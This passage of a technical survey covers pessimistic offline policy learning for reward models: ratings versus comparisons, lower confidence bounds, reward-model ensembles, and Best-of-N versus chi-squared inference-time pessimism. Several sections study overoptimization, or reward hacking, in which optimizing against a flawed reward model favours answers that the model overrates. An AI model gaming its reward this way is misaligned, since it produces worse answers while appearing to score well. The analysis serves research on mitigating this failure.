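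A separate regression can estimate the average time, but its errors would normally carry over into the reward estimate. To limit this, Sawarni and colleagues construct an orthogonal loss. For linear reward models, the usual method's estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true reward parameters, while the new method's variance grows only linearly. In simulations with linear models and neural networks, and in a task based on preferences between images, the orthogonal loss did better than both the usual loss and a non-orthogonal loss that also used response times.

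The advantage depends on decision times reflecting the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* describes response times as often noisy and confounded, and compares them only within groups of similar cases. Long text answers take more time to read, so a strong preference between them may look weak. An annotator who clicks at random without reading would answer quickly and appear to have strong preferences.

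### Ratings or comparisons

Developers could avoid the link function by asking people for numerical ratings. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) study ratings that distort the reward but keep the right order on average.

In Ji and colleagues' main example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is the square of the reward, as if annotators with strong tastes marked weak answers down especially hard. Two answers worth 0 and 0.1 then have average ratings of 0 and 0.01. With $n$ ratings, the standard error of an average rating shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. We can tell an answer worth $r$ from one worth 0 only if $r^2$ exceeds this error, so $r$ has to be at least of order $n^{-1/4}$. Ji and colleagues prove that worst-case regret is also at least of this order, even if the records cover every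 action equally, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many ratings.

With incomplete coverage, regret may not shrink at all. Ji and colleagues allow rating noise with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. An action with few records can then get a very high average rating by luck. Subtracting a safety margin based only on the variance of the ratings does not always prevent the method from choosing that action.

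Comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model lead to regret of order $1/\sqrt n$ under a suitable coverage condition. This result assumes that the comparisons are undistorted even though the ratings are distorted, so Ji and colleagues also consider annotators who compare the same distorted rewards that they would report as ratings. They prove that, in this case, choosing between two actions takes fewer ratings than comparisons unless the rating noise is large.

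A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the distorted rewards differ by a small amount $g$ and a rating has noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The better action wins a comparison with probability about $\tfrac12 + g/4$, and a win-or-lose label has a standard deviation of about ½. The analyst needs about $16/g^2$ comparisons for the gap to equal two standard errors, or $16\sigma_r^2/g^2$ ratings split equally between the two actions. Ratings therefore need fewer records whenever $\sigma_r$ is below 1, the width of the full reward range.

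Comparisons still have an advantage that this model leaves out because it has only one annotator. If a strict annotator rates one answer and a generous annotator rates the other, the gap between the ratings partly reflects the difference in strictness. When one person compares both answers, that person's strictness cancels. Ji and colleagues also cite studies in which people compared things more accurately than they rated them, and think this is probably why comparisons succeed in practice. A taste for length or flattery does not cancel in a comparison, because it favours one of the two answers, and it can break the assumption that the distorted rewards keep the answers in the right order.

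## Penalizing uncertainty

Pessimistic methods rank options by a *lower confidence bound*, a number that an option's true value exceeds with high probability. For an option with estimate $\hat v_i$ and standard error $\sigma_i$, the usual bound is $\hat v_i - z\sigma_i$, where the decision maker chooses $z$. An option with few records has a large standard error, so it needs a higher estimate to rank first than an option with many records does.

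In the ten-option example, the best option is worth 0.6 and has by far the smallest standard error. With $z = 2$, its lower bound averages 0.5, and the highest of the other nine lower bounds averages about 0.37.

| Standard errors subtracted | Picks the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 3% | 0.097 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.066 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.003 |

Shrinkage did nearly as well as subtracting two standard errors, but only with a well-chosen prior, which pessimism doesn't need.

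With $z = 2$, all ten bounds hold at once in only 79% of datasets. Raising that to 95% takes a $z$ of about 2.6 for ten options and 5.3 for a million, so the penalty grows slowly with the number of options.

Standard errors estimated from a few records can be badly wrong. If an action succeeded in all three of its records, the sample variance is zero and so is the penalty. A safer bound uses the number of records $n_a$. For $K$ actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that

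$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n_a}}$$

is below the true average reward of every action with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Why only good policies need coverage

Suppose a lower bound $L(\pi) \le V(\pi)$ holds for every policy in the class, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest bound. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, use the same three-part split of regret as the section on doubly robust scores, with $L$ in place of the estimated value. The middle part still cannot be positive. The last part, $L(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$, now cannot be positive either, which leaves

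$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*).$$

If each estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ is within $b(\pi)$ of the truth, choosing the policy that maximizes $L(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) - b(\pi)$ gives regret of at most $2b(\pi^*)$. The same argument bounds the regret of the plug-in method, which maximizes $\hat V(\pi)$, by $b(\pi^*) + b(\hat\pi)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy it chooses and may be the worst-covered policy in the class.

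The derivation holds for any policy $\pi$, not just the best policy $\pi^*$. The pessimistic choice therefore satisfies $V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi) - 2b(\pi)$ for every $\pi$, so it does nearly as well as any policy the records cover well, even if they hardly cover the best one.

Usually $b$ allows only for random noise, but it can also allow for a misspecified reward model if the analyst knows $\varepsilon$, the model's root mean squared error on logged actions. The average error under $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$, so subtracting that amount from the predicted value gives a lower bound on the true value. In the example with three answers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.085. A policy that always gives the best answer scores $0.9 - 0.085\sqrt{2.04} \approx 0.78$, and one that always gives the rare, overrated answer scores $1.0 - 0.085\sqrt{50} \approx 0.40$. If the policy may mix answers, the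 highest-scoring mixture gives the rare answer 7% of the time and has a true value of 0.86. Subtracting $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ is a form of chi-squared penalty, which the next section applies to sampled answers.

An analyst can estimate $\varepsilon$ from held-out records by subtracting the noise variance from the mean squared prediction error. But if the labels are distorted, the estimate does not include that distortion, so the penalty is too small.

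### A problem that defeats the plug-in method

Li and colleagues also give an example, based on earlier work, in which the two methods behave very differently. The first of $A$ actions always gives a reward of 0.99, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The logging policy takes the first action half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on.

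For every sample size $n$ up to $2^A$, some action has a propensity between $1/n$ and $2/n$. This action has at least a 10% chance of appearing exactly once, and when it does, its recorded reward is 1 half the time. The plug-in method then ranks it above the action worth 0.99. Average regret is therefore at least 0.02 at every sample size from 8 to $2^A$.

The true figure is much higher, because several actions have so few records that they can get a perfect average by luck. With 20 actions and 1,000 records, at least one action does so about two times in three, so average regret is about 0.33. Regret starts to fall only beyond about a million records, when even the rarest actions appear several times.

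The pessimistic rule's regret shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the Hoeffding lower bound is about 0.91 for the first action and −0.73 for an action with a single success.

When a policy covers many situations, the method also depends on how the analyst combines their uncertainties. Suppose the reward model has $d$ unknown parameters. One approach scores each policy by its worst value over an ellipsoid of parameter vectors around the estimate. The ellipsoid needs a radius of about $\sqrt d$ standard errors to cover the errors of all $d$ parameters, so the worst case can be an error of that size in a single parameter. A box excludes this case by limiting each parameter's error separately.

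Li and colleagues prove that the box's regret bound is never worse than the ellipsoid's, apart from logarithmic factors. They also construct problems where the ellipsoid's actual regret is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, that factor is about 10. If each combination of situation and action has its own parameter, using the box means computing a separate lower bound for each action and comparing those bounds within each situation.

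### The case for neutral and optimistic rules

Suppose there are two options, one worth 0.6 and estimated with a standard error of 0.05, the other worth 0.9 and estimated with a standard error of 0.25. The plug-in rule picks the better option 88% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate lowers this to 35%, and adding two raises it to 99.7%.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse all three rules together. Action $i$ has $n_i$ records, an average reward between 0 and 1, and noise with tails no heavier than a standard normal's. The rule picks the action with the highest

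$$\hat r_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes it pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, like the plug-in method, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic.

For any $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ a suitably small constant, worst-case regret is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}}.$$

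No method can have worst-case regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$. All three rules are therefore *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method can have much lower worst-case regret.

The least-recorded action determines the worst case for every rule, because it might be the best action or only appear to be. The example above is consistent with this because its best action makes up half the records. If one of the rare actions had been the best, the pessimistic rule would have missed it.

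Xiao and colleagues then bound the regret on each particular problem. Apart from a small extra term, regret is at most the minimum over actions $i$ of the expression in the table, where $\Delta_i$ is how far action $i$ falls short of the best and $\ell$ is $\log(k/\delta)$.

| Rule | Regret bound | Data that favour a low bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\Delta_i + \sqrt{8\ell/n_i}$ | A good action has many records |
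| Neutral | $\Delta_i + \sqrt{2\ell/n_i} + \max_{j \text{ worse than } i}\sqrt{2\ell/n_j}$ | A good action and all worse actions have many records |
| Optimistic | $\Delta_i + \max_{j \text{ worse than } i}\sqrt{8\ell/n_j}$ | All actions worse than some good action have many records |

The pessimistic rule's condition is usually the easiest to meet because it requires only one good action. If five of ten actions have many records and the rest have one each, the pessimistic bound is lower than the optimistic bound for at least 251 of the 252 possible choices of those five.

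Simulations of actual regret gave consistent results. With 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did best when the logging policy often took the best or tenth-best action and rarely took the others, while the optimistic rule did best when the logging policy rarely took the good actions and spread its choices evenly over the rest. With two actions, each of these rules was best on half of the problems, but the pessimistic rule's share approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

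In these simulations, the actions with many records were chosen at random. If doctors mostly prescribe drugs that work, those drugs have more records, so pessimism does better than it would if the records were spread by chance. But a hospital that has just adopted a better drug has few records of it, and a pessimistic rule would tend to recommend the old one.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems on which the rule's regret is arbitrarily many times that of another rule that is minimax optimal up to a constant. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, with the first action better in one and the second better in the other. A rule biased towards one action does extremely well on the problem where that action is better, but no single rule can do as well on both.

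The theorem concerns ratios of tiny regrets. If the true gap is three times the standard deviation of its estimate, the neutral rule makes the wrong choice 0.13% of the time, and a rule biased by two standard deviations in the right direction does so 0.00003% of the time. The neutral rule's regret is about 4,700 times as large, but few decision makers would care about the difference.

Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism with a *weighted minimax* criterion, which divides regret by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. The pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of optimal under this criterion, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. The criterion gives little weight to regret when the best action has few records, which is where pessimism performs badly. It therefore suits a decision maker who mainly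 wants to avoid missing good options that the data cover well, but it is less suitable for one who suspects that the logging policy avoided the best option.

### Lower bounds from comparisons

For language models, the data are usually comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao extended pessimism to this case in 2023, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build on their method. They assume that the reward is linear, $r^*(x,a) = \theta^\top\phi(x,a)$, where the features $\phi$ come from a pretrained language model without its last layer. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$, and the true $\theta$ lies with high probability in an ellipsoid around it. If $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average of the features over the policy's answers, the lowest value of the policy within the ellipsoid is

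$$\hat\theta^\top\bar\phi(\pi) - \gamma\sqrt{\bar\phi(\pi)^\top H^{-1}\,\bar\phi(\pi)}.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much information the comparisons provide about each direction of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty is large for a policy whose answers have features that the comparisons hardly covered.

In a simpler example without features, suppose annotators compared answer A with answer B 1,000 times and with each of twenty other answers four times. A's true reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, so A should win 73% of the time. Each of the twenty has a 6% chance of winning at least three of its four comparisons, and there is about a 72% chance that at least one does. An answer that wins three gets an estimated lead of 1.1 over A, so the plug-in method prefers it. The standard error of that lead is about 1.15, so subtracting two standard errors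 gives −1.2, and the pessimistic rule still chooses A.

The analyst can estimate only differences in reward from comparisons, so each lower bound must be relative to a baseline. In this example the baseline is A, which therefore has no penalty. A different baseline changes the penalties and can change the choice. The reference policy's average answer is a natural baseline if the aim is to improve on that policy.

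Liu and colleagues use a simulation to compare the pessimistic policy with a *greedy* one, which maximizes the fitted reward. As comparisons accumulated, the error in $\hat\theta$ fell, but the greedy policy's regret stayed roughly constant. They cite a theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a non-pessimistic policy's regret has a constant lower bound in some cases. On a fixed problem with bounded features, however, greedy regret is at most a constant times the error in $\hat\theta$, so it must eventually fall, even though it stayed flat at the sample sizes in the simulation.

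The pessimistic policy's regret bound shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's average features. Both the bound and the penalty assume that the linear reward model is correct, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor representation would cause systematic errors.

Collecting better data can shrink the penalty by reducing the uncertainty behind it. Liu and colleagues choose which pairs to label, and which annotator should label them, to shrink the ellipsoid as fast as possible. The most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. If one answer's reward is higher by 4, a consistent annotator almost always picks it. An annotator for whom the gap counts half as much makes more mistakes, but each label provides about 1.5 times as much information about the size of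 the gap.

On PRISM, a dataset in which people scored two to four answers to each question, a reward model trained on the selected labels picked answers with an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for a model trained on randomly selected labels. Answers were chosen by highest predicted reward, without a penalty for uncertainty, so the result supports the data collection but not the pessimism.

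### Ensembles of reward models

A large neural network has no simple ellipsoid of plausible parameters. A common substitute is to train several reward models with different random seeds or subsets of the data and to penalize disagreement:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \hat r_j(x,a) - k\cdot\mathrm{sd}_j\big(\hat r_j(x,a)\big).$$

Another version takes the lowest of the $m$ scores. With five models whose errors are independent and normal, the lowest score is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

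Disagreement measures only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the scores across models is then about 0.32, but the error of a five-model average has a standard deviation of 0.96, so the penalty is based on about a third of the true uncertainty. If all five models score the rare answer in the three-answer example 0.6 too high, they agree perfectly and the penalty is zero.

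The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors when they all learn from the same labels. If annotators favour long answers, every model will probably overrate length, and adding more models won't reveal the error. Optimizing against the ensemble then moves the policy towards answers that all the models overrate.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used a larger reward model as the truth and found that penalizing disagreement among an ensemble's reward models, or taking their lowest score, reduced overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but policies could still exploit errors that all members shared. Both papers used models much weaker than today's, so the size of the benefit may be different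 now.

### Penalizing weighted and doubly robust scores

Pessimism can also use weighted or doubly robust scores. With $\hat\Gamma_i(\pi)$ for the score of record $i$, the analyst chooses the policy with the highest

$$\hat V(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\hat\Gamma_i(\pi)\big)}{n}}.$$

Swaminathan and Joachims introduced this penalty in 2015 for inverse propensity weighting. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins explain in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023) that, with the penalty, the main term of the regret bound depends on the variance of the policy one wants to compete with instead of the largest variance of any policy. A smaller term, of order $1/n$, still depends on the largest weight in the class.

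The sample variance can be small even for the most uncertain policies. If the rare action from the section on doubly robust scores, which the reward model overrates at 0.8, never appears in the records, every score is 0.8, the sample variance is zero, and the pessimistic estimate is still 0.8. Inverse propensity weighting has a similar problem when the feedback is a loss, because an action that never appears has an estimated loss of zero and no variance.

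When propensities are known, they can be used to measure the uncertainty in a policy's estimated value, even if an action it chooses is missing from the data. In *Policy Learning "without" Overlap* (2022), Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang use them to compute lower bounds for doubly robust estimates. Their regret bound depends on the complexity of the policy class and on how well the data cover the best policy's actions. Unlike Athey and Wager's guarantee, it allows the propensities of bad actions to approach zero.

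Wang and colleagues propose a simpler penalty called the *pseudo-loss*:

$$\beta\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\mu(a\mid x_i)}.$$

For a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, the average estimates the coverage coefficient. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.002 for an action with a propensity of 50% and 1 for an action with a propensity of 0.1%, whether or not the action appears in the records.

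The pseudo-loss is also easier to optimize. It adds a fixed penalty of $\beta/\mu(a \mid x_i)$ to each action, so a standard cost-sensitive classification algorithm can find the policy. The variance penalty doesn't split into separate terms for each record, and it usually makes the problem non-convex. However, the pseudo-loss has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

### Head-to-head tests

Wang and colleagues turned four classification datasets into simulated logged feedback. They varied the number of records and actions, the kind of loss and the logging policy, for 24 settings per dataset. The pseudo-loss improved on the same method without a penalty in 99.5% of the conditions, with a median gain of 11.7%. The variance penalty had a median gain of 19.1% where they could apply it, but its implementation was about ten times slower.

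The next table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100, on two of the datasets. The logging policy was a good classifier that acted at random 10% of the time.

| Dataset and score | No penalty | Pseudo-loss | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, inverse propensity weighting | 45.5 | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Letter, doubly robust | 43.1 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| PenDigits, inverse propensity weighting | 26.4 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
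| PenDigits, doubly robust | 21.3 | 18.5 | 15.7 |

On the Letter data, switching to doubly robust scores without a penalty lowers the loss by 2.4 points, while adding the pseudo-loss to inverse propensity weighting lowers it by 13.9. On PenDigits, the two changes help about equally, and combining doubly robust scores with the variance penalty gives the lowest loss.

Part of the gain may again come from coding outcomes as losses, which makes inverse propensity weighting without a penalty optimistic rather than neutral. This can't explain all of the gain, because doubly robust scores avoid the problem and still improve with a penalty.

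The pseudo-loss helped almost everywhere, although a third of the settings had a bad logging policy, which should favour optimism. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues used half of the records to choose $\beta$, which allowed for a small penalty where a large one would hurt. They did not test the ordinary plug-in method, which fits a reward model to the recorded losses without weights.

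Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested a plug-in method in *Offline Neural Contextual Bandits*. They trained a neural network to predict rewards and used it with and without a penalty for actions unlike those in the records. The pessimistic version had much lower regret on four real datasets, including the MNIST handwritten digits, and about the same regret on one of three synthetic tasks. The logging policy took the best action at least 90% of the time, the pattern that most favours pessimism. A rule that copied the most common action in each situation would also have done very well on this data.

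*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison. Its learner, Online Pessimistic Policy Learning (O2PL), maximizes a clipped inverse-propensity estimate minus a penalty on the variability of the weights. Girard and colleagues used the Open Bandit Pipeline, a software library for learning from logged feedback, to compare O2PL with standard direct (plug-in), inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust learners. All four learned from the same records, and the simulations gave each policy's exact value. O2PL did especially well when coverage was weak or the reward model was misspecified.

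A second experiment gradually reduced the smallest propensity. All four learners got worse, but O2PL stayed ahead throughout, most clearly at moderate coverage. When propensities were extremely small, the problem became hard for every method because a penalty cannot replace missing records.

This is encouraging evidence for pessimism, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. O2PL also differs from the other learners in its clipping and training procedure, and there was no pessimistic version of the direct or doubly robust learner.

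A simpler test by Girard and colleagues changes only the penalty. The test has 500 options whose losses vary by different amounts, and each option's successive losses are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, 500 records are as informative as about 26 independent ones. Adding 2.5 standard errors, adjusted for this correlation, to each estimated loss led to clearly better choices than picking the lowest average loss.

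## Choosing among many sampled answers

Best-of-N is the simplest way to maximize a fitted reward with a language model. It draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. N alone controls how strongly the reward is optimized, so best-of-N is a clean test of the plug-in method.

Best-of-N draws N answers from the reference policy, so it returns any given answer at most N times as often as the reference policy does. If ties are negligible, the coverage coefficient of Best-of-N is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For N = 1,000, these are about 500 and 5.9.

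In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scores a bad answer highest, but the reference policy gives that answer only 2% of the time. Best-of-N then behaves as follows:

| N | Returns the bad answer | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Four samples usually include the best answer and rarely include the bad one. With 19 or more samples, the result is worse than a single random answer, although the score keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*.

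### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of Best-of-N on a given prompt. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy we want to match, $C$ its coverage coefficient, and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is not too small, then, apart from constants,

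$$\text{Regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the reward lost by missing good answers. Best-of-N cannot imitate a policy that gives some answers far more than N times as often as the reference policy does. Consider the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under the reference policy. By Markov's inequality, $\pi^*$ gives answers with a ratio above $M$ at most $C/M$ of the time, so capping the ratios at $M$ lowers expected reward by at most about $C/M$. Imitating the capped policy takes about $M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples.

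The second term is the reward lost to errors in the scores. The coverage coefficient of Best-of-N is at most N, so the coverage inequality bounds its average reward error by $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$.

With $C = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound is smallest near $N = 240$.

| N | Missing good answers | Errors in the scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
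| 100 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At N = 10,000, the bound equals the whole range of rewards and guarantees nothing.

With the best choice of N, the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound therefore shrinks only by a factor of about 100. Huang and colleagues prove that this rate is tight for Best-of-N, since for any N there are well-covered problems on which its regret is of about that order. The lower bound that applies to every method, by contrast, is linear in $\varepsilon$.

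Best-of-N does better if $\pi^*$ never gives any answer more than $C_\infty$ times as often as the reference policy does, because the first term then shrinks exponentially, like $e^{-N/C_\infty}$. This happens when answers are simply right or wrong. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are right, a policy that gives only those answers, in their usual proportions, gives each one 4 times as often. Both $C$ and $C_\infty$ are then 4, and the bound falls to about 0.05 at $N = 18$. In such cases tuned Best-of-N matches the linear rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

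### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the number of samples from the strength of the optimization. It aims for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C(\pi) - 1\big).$$

The penalty is $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives the reference policy multiplied by a truncated linear weight:

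$$\pi(a \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, w(a), \qquad w(a) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

Answers that score below the threshold $\lambda$ get zero probability, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score. The threshold also acts as the normalizing constant, because its value must make the probabilities add up to 1.

The algorithm can't list every possible answer to find $\lambda$, so it estimates $\lambda$ from N samples by choosing the value at which their weights average 1. Suppose five samples score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and $\beta = 0.2$. The threshold $\lambda$ is then 0.467, and the top three answers get weights of 0.67, 1.67 and 2.67. Among these five samples, the target policy would choose those three 13%, 33% and 53% of the time.

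The algorithm then uses *rejection sampling*. It goes through sampled answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Here the acceptance probability would be 1 for an answer that scores 1.0 and 0.25 for an answer that scores 0.6.

The guarantee follows in a few lines if we ignore sampling error. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a penalized score as $\pi^*$. Applying the coverage inequality to both policies gives

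$$\text{Regret} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \frac{\beta}{2}C(\pi^*) + \Big[\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)} - \frac{\beta}{2}C(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket contains the chosen policy's possible error minus its penalty. The error grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient and the penalty grows with the coefficient itself, so the bracket never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/2\beta$, however far the policy moves from the reference. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$ gives regret of at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}$. With the values in the table above, this bound is 0.04, compared with 0.23 for the best N.

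More samples do not weaken the guarantee, because $\beta$ fixes the target policy and $N$ determines only how closely the algorithm approximates it. Up to a logarithmic factor, around $1/\beta$ samples are enough, which is about 200 in this case. Performance can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but the guarantee still holds.

The ideal $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C(\pi^*)$, which a developer rarely knows. Choosing N for best-of-N poses a similar problem, and in the worst case best-of-N does not achieve this guarantee even when the developer knows both quantities.

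### Why a KL penalty is weaker

The usual KL penalty also keeps a policy near the reference, but it grows too slowly when the policy often gives answers that are very rare under the reference. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores that answer at 1 and makes no other errors. The root mean squared error under the reference policy is then 0.001. If a new policy gives this answer 10% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy, the reward model overestimates the new policy's value by 0.1, or 100 times the root mean squared error.

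This policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 1.1, slightly less than that of Best-of-8, so a KL limit that allows Best-of-8 would also allow this policy. The chi-squared penalty instead uses the coverage coefficient, which is about 10,000 for this policy and about 4 for Best-of-8, whose bias amplification cannot exceed about 2.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues prove that the KL-penalized policy can fail to achieve the guarantee above, whatever the value of $\beta$. They also bring the chi-squared penalty into training by changing one line of DPO, adding the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to its logarithm in the implied reward. The resulting guarantee, like other pessimistic ones, requires good coverage only of the policy one wants to match.

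The KL penalty is also harder to apply by rejection sampling. Its weights are proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.05$ they can differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, while the chi-squared weights are at most about 21.

### Tests with four reward models

Huang and colleagues compared Best-of-N and inference-time pessimism on the GSM8K math problems. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each problem from several small language models. The true reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single random answer, with up to 8,192 samples for each method.

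| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, Best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, Best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 points for Mistral-7B. With the weakest reward model, the accuracy of Best-of-N first rose with N and then fell below that of a random answer, while pessimism avoided the fall. With some of the better reward models, accuracy kept rising with N, so there was no fall for pessimism to prevent. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a right answer. Best-of-N therefore always picks a right answer to that problem when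 N is large enough, and being cautious about high scores can only reduce accuracy.

The table also gives pessimism an advantage, because it uses the best $\beta$ for each case but a fixed N. When Huang and colleagues tuned N as well, the two methods performed similarly, as their theory predicts for tasks where answers are right or wrong. The experiments therefore support using pessimism to protect against choosing too large an N, but they don't show that it improves on a well-chosen N. A smaller test on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show which method was better.

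*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) repeated the comparison on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with N up to 1,024. Best-of-N again overoptimized as N grew. The chi-squared method was robust but stopped improving early, so it missed gains where the reward model was reliable. The paper's new method picks a penalty between KL and chi-squared for each prompt, with a more cautious penalty when many sampled answers score close to the maximum. It reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared method and did not decline as Best-of-N did.

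This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the method uses only the scores, and one cannot determine from the scores alone whether the high ones are correct. Second, the formula that Hsu and colleagues give for the chi-squared weights omits the threshold $\lambda$ and makes the weight proportional to the score, so an answer that scores 1.0 never gets more than twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. With the threshold, a small enough $\beta$ brings the policy as close to greedy as one likes, so the early plateau may be partly due to the simplified formula.

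### Win rate instead of expected reward

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about Best-of-N than the 2025 analysis, which Block co-wrote. They point out that in the earlier experiments, tuned Best-of-N had mostly matched or beaten the chi-squared method, or had needed fewer samples. They argue that the earlier theory used the wrong goal and the wrong measure of error.

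Their goal is the probability of beating an answer from the reference policy, which is also what DRPO maximizes. Their measure of error, the *pairwise error* $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is the share of pairs of reference answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with a disagreement over a tie counting half. Let $E_M$ be the share of $\pi^*$'s probability that is lost when its ratios to the reference policy are capped at $M$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret in win rate is at most of order

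$$N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_N.$$

In the worst case, no method that works from sampled answers and their scores can beat the best trade-off between these two terms by more than a constant factor. Tuned Best-of-N is therefore optimal for this goal, up to a logarithmic factor.

Win rate depends only on an answer's rank. With a perfect reward model, Best-of-N beats a reference answer $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 91% for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100. Further sampling adds almost nothing to the win rate, so N can stay small, which limits the harm that errors in the reward model can do.

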